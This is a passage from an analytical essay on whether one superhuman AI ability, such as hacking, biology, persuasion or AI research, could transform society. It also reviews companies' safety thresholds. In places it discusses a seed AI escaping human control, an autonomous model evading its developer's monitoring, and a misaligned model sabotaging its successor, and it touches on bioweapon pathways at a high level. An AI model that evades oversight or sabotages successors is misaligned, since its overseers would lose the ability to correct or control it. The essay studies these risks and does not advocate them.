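Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment that found no statistically significant advantage for attackers when both sides used AI. Real organisations often do worse than the defenders in an experiment because they have old equipment that is hard to repair or replace. Haigh wants organisations to repair weaknesses within hours, take systems offline if nobody can maintain them, and practise recovering from an attack. The NCSC also recommends traps that no legitimate user would touch, which can reveal an AI attacker and slow it down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to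 Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Most of this advice is old, and many organisations have ignored it for years. The assumption that nobody adapts in time is therefore doubtful for a well-run bank but quite plausible for a small hospital with old computers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models have been good at answering biology questions for some time. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) used difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. This is a superhuman result on a written test, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

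Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it (about five people).

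Nine successes are too few to show that the AI made no difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

That uncertainty grows when tasks have to follow one another. Suppose a project needs three such tasks, the AI helps equally with each, and success at one doesn't affect the next. At the estimate of 1.4, the AI would make finishing the project 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). At the ends of the interval, it would make finishing 0.4 times or 18 times as likely. A modest effect on each task could therefore matter a lot, though the calculation doesn't hold if people already succeed often, since no chance can exceed 100 per cent.

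The trial counts against the idea that excellent answers are all a beginner needs. A person can receive correct advice and still spill a sample, misread a result or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Helen Toner has doubts about an AI without hands-on experience advising her husband, a chemist, and those doubts apply even more strongly when the AI is advising a novice.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at noticing mistakes and explaining what to do next. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. They might gain more from an AI that supplied rare knowledge, or less if they already had that knowledge. Anyone evaluating the danger therefore has to consider who is using the AI as well as how much it knows.

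Defence is slower in biology than in computing. Companies can repair some software in hours, but the first large covid-19 vaccination campaigns in Europe and America began about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and that was exceptionally fast. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders and health agencies can watch for outbreaks, which may prevent or limit an attack. If those measures fail, the deaths are permanent, whereas data lost in a cyber attack can be restored if there is a backup.

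### Narrow systems that design weapons

*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that narrowly superhuman AI could help people design new, cheap and extremely destructive weapons. Its examples include swarms of autonomous drones and "mirror life", bacteria made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria, and scientists writing in *Science* in 2024 recommended that nobody create them.

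The essay distinguishes weapons that mainly require knowledge from weapons that mainly require materials and industry. Even if an AI explained everything about nuclear weapons, its user would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take an enormous industrial effort to produce. The essay puts biological weapons and cyberweapons among those that mainly require knowledge. If expertise is what people lack, an AI that supplies it removes the main obstacle.

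The essay's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed, partly because its members had grown a strain of anthrax used in vaccines. The essay concludes that technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

An AI might well have told the cult that it had the wrong strain, but this didn't require superhuman ability, since an ordinary microbiologist could have done the same. Even with the right strain, the project could have failed at a later step, and the trial with novices suggests that advice alone may not be enough to overcome a lack of practical skill.

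The new weapons depend even more on resources other than the AI itself. A system that designed a brilliant drone would need a factory to build thousands of them. The essay supposes that AI would handle difficult experimental steps in creating mirror life, but this requires robots or skilled people as well as knowledge. The claim is plausible for a state with good laboratories and factories. It is much weaker for a small group, yet the essay's argument is so alarming because small groups could obtain such weapons.

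Some people expect AI to give one country power over all the others through superhuman hacking and new weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the advantage to come from superintelligence, with AI that first speeds up its own development and then does military research and runs the weapons. They do not claim that a single narrow ability would be enough.

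### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion provides the most direct comparison between AI and leading human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially useful evidence because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning it, but they are less likely to give away money just to be polite.

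Getting someone to donate is easier than getting them to betray a friend or break the law. People in an experiment have also agreed to take part, whereas most people ignore strangers who want to change their politics. An AI persuader needs a way to reach people, a reason for them to listen and a request they are able and willing to carry out. A large company or government could give it an audience more easily than a lone fraudster.

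Persuading one person can matter a great deal if that person controls something important. An employee who gives a stranger a password may give them access to a whole network, and phishing is already one of the most common ways attacks begin. Persuasion is then part of the hacking, and the attacker can try many employees. Organisations can limit the damage by requiring a second person's approval or a physical security key, which can work even when the employee is deceived.

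### From conversations to elections

AI has changed political opinions in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to chatbots before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections, but the experiment measured stated preferences, not votes.

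Real election campaigns usually persuade very few voters. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had zero effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Contact long before an election sometimes changed opinions at first, but the effect had faded by election day. By then voters had heard many other messages, and most knew which party they preferred.

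The number of people who listen matters as much as how persuasive the AI is. In a two-candidate election with one million voters, if 5 per cent talk to an AI and 3 per cent of those switch sides, 1,500 votes move and the margin changes by 0.3 percentage points. Making the AI three times as persuasive raises this to 0.9 points. If every voter talked to the original AI instead, the margin would change by 6 points. Even 0.3 points could decide a very close election, but the other side could use AI too and cancel much of the effect.

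In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. This advantage is hardly overwhelming, and they thought campaigns could still expand the ordinary methods much more easily. The cost could fall quickly if people began seeking political advice from chatbots they already use, because the chatbots would already have an audience.

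A very weak message can also affect many people if it reaches enough of them. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) estimates that a message Facebook showed its users on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections led to about 340,000 extra votes, directly and through users' friends. The message changed the behaviour of only a tiny fraction of those who saw it. Facebook had this effect because its audience was so large, and it needed no unusual skill at persuasion. An AI with extraordinary skill but no audience would lack this source of influence.

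### Hacking is the closest fit

Hacking fits the argument best of the three abilities. AI models have completed long attacks without human help, and much of what they need is available online to anyone who can pay for computing power. Many of the victims can't repair their systems quickly. There is no comparable evidence that AI can get an unskilled person through the practical work of making a biological weapon. The evidence of superhuman performance is better for persuasion, but nobody has shown that persuasion gives an AI's owner control over large numbers of people.

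Even hacking has not yet come close to a transformative or catastrophic effect. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017 and one of the most expensive in history, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, or about 0.01 per cent of the world's yearly output. To kill ten million people, Sotala's minimum for a catastrophe, hackers would probably have to disable essential services in many places for a long time. That would take many successful attacks on systems that differ from one another, most of which have people who can restart them or run them by hand.

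A pathogen could kill that many people without separate attacks on each place, because it spreads by itself. The argument that one ability is enough is therefore best supported for hacking, where a catastrophe is hard to produce. It is poorly supported for biology, even though a single success there could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The weak evidence for biology is not very reassuring, since the main trial is small and tested models that are more than a year old.

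## Faster AI research as the capability that could produce the others

AI research is the strongest candidate for a single ability that is enough for transformative impact, because a system that is superhuman at it might be able to build the abilities it lacks, either in itself or in a successor. A system that is superhuman at hacking but poor at everything else would need somebody to supply whatever else that impact requires.

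### How one ability could turn into others

Bostrom thought that an AI with some narrow skills could use them to acquire others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to build social skills. In his takeover scenario, people make a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work. Its intelligence then rises very quickly, and it may develop every superpower it still lacks. Only after this does it make its long-term plan and escape human control.

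Other strengths can also produce new abilities, but less directly. One reader in the same discussion suggested that a share-trading AI could have its own version of an intelligence explosion by hiring more and more people. But employees can resign or call the police, and abilities gained by hiring are harder to keep and copy than those an AI builds into its successor.

Skill at AI research would not be enough to build every ability. To teach a model social skills, a developer needs examples of good and bad conversations, or some way to tell which of the model's attempts worked. An automated researcher could simulate people, but it would still have to check the simulation against real people. For the reasons Toner gives, it would probably fix weaknesses in programming and mathematics much sooner than weaknesses in business strategy or laboratory work.

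A good objection to using Bostrom's scenario as an example of a single sufficient ability is that the system doesn't stay narrow. If the seed AI acquires all the superpowers before it acts, it is a broad system by the time it takes over the world. The scenario shows how one superhuman ability could start a process that transforms society, but it doesn't show that a system with only that ability could finish it. Even so, anyone who waited for a broad system before worrying might have very little time to respond once it arrived.

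The objection is weaker if the AI researcher builds another specialist, such as a system that is superhuman at designing proteins and useless at everything else. Society could then change a great deal without any broadly capable system, although the change would depend on two superhuman abilities.

AI research also requires a fairly broad set of skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI that could do all of this without people would already be good at planning, programming and weighing evidence.

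### When each improvement speeds up the next

An AI that doubles the speed of research once lets researchers make two years of progress every year, but the pace then stays constant. Research keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Suppose we divide progress into rounds, each of which improves AI by the same amount. Every round multiplies the speed of research by g, and multiplies the work that the next round requires by d. If the first round takes a time T, round n takes

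T × (d/g)^(n − 1).

The table shows three invented cases in which the first round takes 12 months.

| Speed-up per round (g) | Growth in difficulty (d) | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 10 months | 5.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 14.4 months | 24.9 months | 61.9 months |

In the first case, the rounds get shorter so quickly that even an endless series of them would take only 72 months. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic, and in mathematics the point where it would become infinite is called a singularity. Nothing in the real world grows without limit, and they point out that natural systems usually run into frictions long before that point, which bend the curve into an S shape. Nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

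In the third case, AI can't keep progress accelerating by itself. Progress doesn't have to slow down, though, because g includes only the speed-up that comes from better AI, and companies also hire people and buy computers.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops in AI research "not currently strong enough". Newer evidence suggests that AI has sped up research a great deal, but it is hard to translate that speedup into values of g and d. A year of doubled progress could be the start of an explosion or a single jump to a faster pace. To tell which, we would need to see whether the next improvements came faster still.

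### What a 52-fold speed-up is worth

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

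Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, which seems fair compared with what a person could do in a working day, but it doesn't report what the best engineers could achieve in a month. It also says the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52.

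Even a genuine 52-fold speed-up would affect only part of the work. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes S times as fast, where

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Nobody has published what share of AI research consists of work like Anthropic's test, so the shares in this table are only illustrative.

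| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall gain if s = 52 | Overall gain if s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

If the AI can do 30 per cent of research tasks, replacing a 52-fold speed-up on those tasks with an unlimited one makes hardly any difference to the overall pace of research. Raising the share to 90 per cent, with the speed-up still at 52-fold, makes research six times as fast as it was at 30 per cent. At this stage, the AI's usefulness depends much more on how many research tasks it can do than on how well it does its best one.

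Amdahl's law also limits the feedback. If f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, stays at 90 per cent, research can never become more than ten times as fast. If each round requires 25 per cent more work than the last, the twelfth requires 11.6 times as much as the first, so it takes longer than the first even at the maximum speed. For research to keep accelerating without more people or computers, AI would have to take over a growing share of the work, which requires breadth at least across the tasks that make up AI research.

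Anthropic has already found one such limit. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and it produced code faster than people could review it. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes first. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, so people still need to look for the rest.

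Amdahl's law also gives a reason to doubt that progress grows in proportion to the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. A reader discussing an essay by Kwa pointed out that if coding had taken half of people's time and the rest of their work was a strict bottleneck, their output of useful code could at most double. By the same reasoning, an eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, much of the extra code is less valuable, or AI has sped up other parts of the job too. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

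### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to inform the public, but the company produces the figures itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. It led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic found no work that Claude did fully autonomously, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use.

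We can't use the 26 per cent as f in Amdahl's law, because the index doesn't measure how much faster the work became. Suppose Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, collaborates on 64 per cent and does nothing on the rest. If the work it leads became ten times as fast and the work it collaborates on became twice as fast, research as a whole would be 2.2 times as fast. If those speedups were only 3 and 1.2 times, research as a whole would be 1.4 times as fast. These speedups are invented, and the index is equally consistent with either set.

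In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By autumn, users of its most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

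Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find these questions hard to answer accurately. An engineer may overestimate Claude's help by remembering the afternoon it did a week's work and forgetting the day spent debugging its code.

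Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that standard tests may not reflect how much AI automates real research. These tests also can't show whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. The paper therefore proposes also measuring other things, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's public statements in the summer and early autumn of 2026 put the overall speed-up below two. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible.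 In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its risks, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates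 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

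METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. The September system card and METR's report therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, because progress may have doubled without AI alone having doubled it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers move faster, and METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. This matters because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,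 2026) calls AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability.

METR's result also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the ones AI already does best. It doesn't show that faster research is improving AI where it is weak. Research could double in speed and mostly improve what AI already does well.

### Computing power and experiments

Researchers can't know whether an idea for improving AI works until they test it, and testing takes computing power. An AI that has a thousand good ideas an hour may have to wait weeks for the computing power to try one of them. This wait could limit how fast AI research advances, however clever the AI is.

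In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to double despite this limit. She works at METR but did not take part in its study or see the redacted evidence. She starts from the premise that AI improves through both better software and more computing power, so if only software speeds up, its pace must more than double for total progress to double.

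*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used for training grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better methods are worth another 9-fold, which together make about a 40-fold improvement. Doubling that pace means achieving two years' improvement, or about 1,640-fold, in one year. If computing power still grows 4.5-fold, better methods must supply about 365-fold, which would previously have taken them 2.7 years. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

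Her second step concerns experiments. She assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for experiments are equally important, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to

√(research work × computing power).

If computing power stays on its old path, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much research work. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the amount needed keeps rising. She puts it at about 10 times today's level, as if every researcher did ten days' work in one. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers are rough and a slightly different formula would change the estimate. For example, if research work counted for only a third of the result, doubling or tripling the pace would take 8 to 27 times as much of it.

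In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold gain in researchers' work produces only a twofold gain in AI progress. The calculation assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If instead the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited research work could only double the pace of software progress.

One reply to this worry is that better software can substitute for chips. If researchers halve the computing power an experiment needs, they can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. METR was also confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. This is good evidence that AI progress can speed up while computing power grows at its usual rate, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

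The other reply, that AI could learn everything it needs from small, cheap experiments, is less convincing. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and only an expensive experiment could have revealed that.

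### Research judgement

In that project, people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Many researchers think AI still lacks this kind of judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

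An independent test in July 2026 also found that AI agents were much better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and newer models may do better.

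Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's better 64 per cent of the time.

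In these moments the person had made a poor choice, which was relatively easy to beat. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. With rates of 64 per cent for poor choices and 20 per cent for good ones, the AI would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if people chose well in fewer than about a third of cases. The steady improvement between models is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that AI's research judgement has reached the human level.

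Anthropic argues that AI may not need much judgement to speed up research, because great new ideas come years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Genewein and colleagues also attribute past gains in efficiency mainly to many small improvements. If people spent 5 per cent of the original time setting the direction and AI did the rest instantly, research would still be 20 times as fast.

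But that 5 per cent of the work may become a larger share. When experiments become easier to run, people have more results to interpret and more ideas to choose from. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. Poor judgement also wastes computing power. If AI doubles the number of experiments but the share worth running halves, the company learns no more than before.

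Judgement may improve like everything else. Anthropic notes that models once failed to explain jokes or work out what other people were thinking, and later became good at both. A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months. Those projects would involve many decisions about what to try next, so an AI that could complete them reliably would have overcome much of this weakness in judgement.

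### From faster AI research to a changed world

Even fully automated AI research would transform society only if the resulting AI did something outside the laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI does grows vastly faster. If AI contributed as much research effort as people do, and its contribution then grew tenfold in a year, the total would become about 5.5 times as large.

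The paper predicts that fields such as mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and that particle physics and drug development would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive. Anthropic makes the same point about its own technology. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. The delays that limited AlphaFold's effect on medicine would therefore still apply to a much more capable successor.

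Some of the same delays make harmful effects more dangerous. Laws, elections and safety reviews would not speed up with the technology, so people would have less time to respond to each new weapon or method of attack. By the paper's calculation, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

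## Safety thresholds that any one capability can trigger

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require added safeguards, for several separate dangers. Under this disjunctive rule, crossing one threshold is enough to call for a response. A model can therefore go without added safeguards only if it is below the threshold in every listed domain, which is a conjunctive condition.

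### What the companies list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

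In the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's overall risk was its highest score in any category, and OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o, for example, scored low in three of the four categories but medium in persuasion, so its overall score was medium. The 2025 version has no overall score, and the safeguards depend on which threshold the model reaches.

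| Threshold reached | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| High in AI self-improvement | Strong security |
| Critical in any category | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

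Matching safeguards to each danger makes sense, since training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a hacker. It also means that a false alarm about biology need not restrict programmers. But the matching can be too narrow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that did much of OpenAI's research could also do great harm, for example by sabotaging its successor.

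Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. Deciding whether a model or company has crossed its threshold for automated AI research can take a lot of judgement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely.

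On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because a company's pace of research can meet the threshold even if none of its current models does. METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private August report that overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2.

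Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test models more thoroughly for misalignment. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but will not promise to follow them if other developers don't.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", which mark where a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. So two companies can judge the same model differently even though both let a single capability trigger a threshold.

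### Thresholds that combine several abilities

Many entries on these lists describe a whole job, which makes them closer to sufficient bundles of abilities than to single abilities. A model can reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which takes planning and persistence as well as skill at finding flaws. It can reach the Critical level in biology by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, once someone connects it to the right equipment. Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers would take even more abilities.

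Such a rule is harder to trigger if it requires a model to meet every condition instead of any one. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems *or* plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* joined the two conditions with "as well as", which implies that a model must meet both. If a model had an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each condition, it would have a 75 per cent chance of being rated Critical under OpenAI's wording and a 25 per cent chance under the newspaper's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* based Astra's Critical rating on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, which was enough without the other condition.

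OpenAI also worries that a model that combines hacking with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, might get around the company's monitoring and make every other risk harder to control. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy but doesn't set High and Critical thresholds for it. Instead, it proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is also High or Critical in any of the three main categories.

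### Europe starts with general capability

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for AI models to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a model must be broad to be covered at all. It poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

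The European Commission can also designate a model itself, and the model doesn't need any particular dangerous ability to qualify. The criteria include the model's size, training data and benchmark results, how well it adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is, and how many people and businesses use it.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and a developer can predict it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to which danger the model poses, and better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, says the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI also applies its own rules to small models distilled from larger ones if the small models' abilities improve unexpectedly.

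In the EU, general capability determines which models must be assessed for specific risks, and any one of those risks can then require action. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

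This leaves a gap for specialized models. A small model that was superhuman at designing toxins but useless at everything else might not count as general-purpose, and its training might use far less than 10²⁵ operations. If one capability can be enough for a catastrophe, a law that first requires a model to be general-purpose could miss the clearest example of that risk.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

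The case for acting on a single ability rests mainly on the difference in cost between two mistakes. Let p be the chance that a model would cause severe harm without added safeguards, H the cost of that harm, e the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × e × H > C.

Suppose a harm would cost $200 billion, and safeguards costing $1 billion would halve its probability. The safeguards are worth the money if the probability of the harm without them is above 1 per cent. A developer can therefore be right to adopt safeguards against a harm that will probably never happen.

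Some harms are also permanent, whereas a company can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking an ability is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy in practice.

False alarms have drawbacks, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. According to Business Standard, an OpenAI vice president told reporters that the extra measures for Astra might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Restrictions can even make people less safe. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously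 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If OpenAI had barred all use of the model, those flaws might have stayed open until an attacker found them.

Doctors face the same choice between missed cases and false alarms. They sometimes give a patient two tests for a disease and treat the combined result as positive if either test is positive. Suppose each test catches 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people, and the two tests' errors are independent.

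| Rule | Cases caught | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% |
| Either test positive | 96% | 19% |
| Both tests positive | 64% | 1% |

The "either positive" rule misses only 4 per cent of cases but nearly doubles the false alarms. It suits screening for a disease that is deadly if untreated. Before major surgery, doctors may prefer that both tests be positive.

The comparison with AI is not exact, because the two medical tests look for the same disease, while a biology test and a hacking test look for different dangers. Adding a hacking test would not catch a model that could help make a pathogen. The comparison fits better when a developer looks for two signs of the same danger. For example, OpenAI treats self-improvement as Critical if it has either a superhuman research agent (an early sign) or research that has run five times as fast as in 2024 for several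 months (a late sign).

The false alarms add up in the same way whether the dangers are the same or different. If a developer gives a safe model ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40 per cent. If the tests always made their mistakes together, it would be only 5 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere between, because the tests are different but the same team often runs them on the same model with the same tools.

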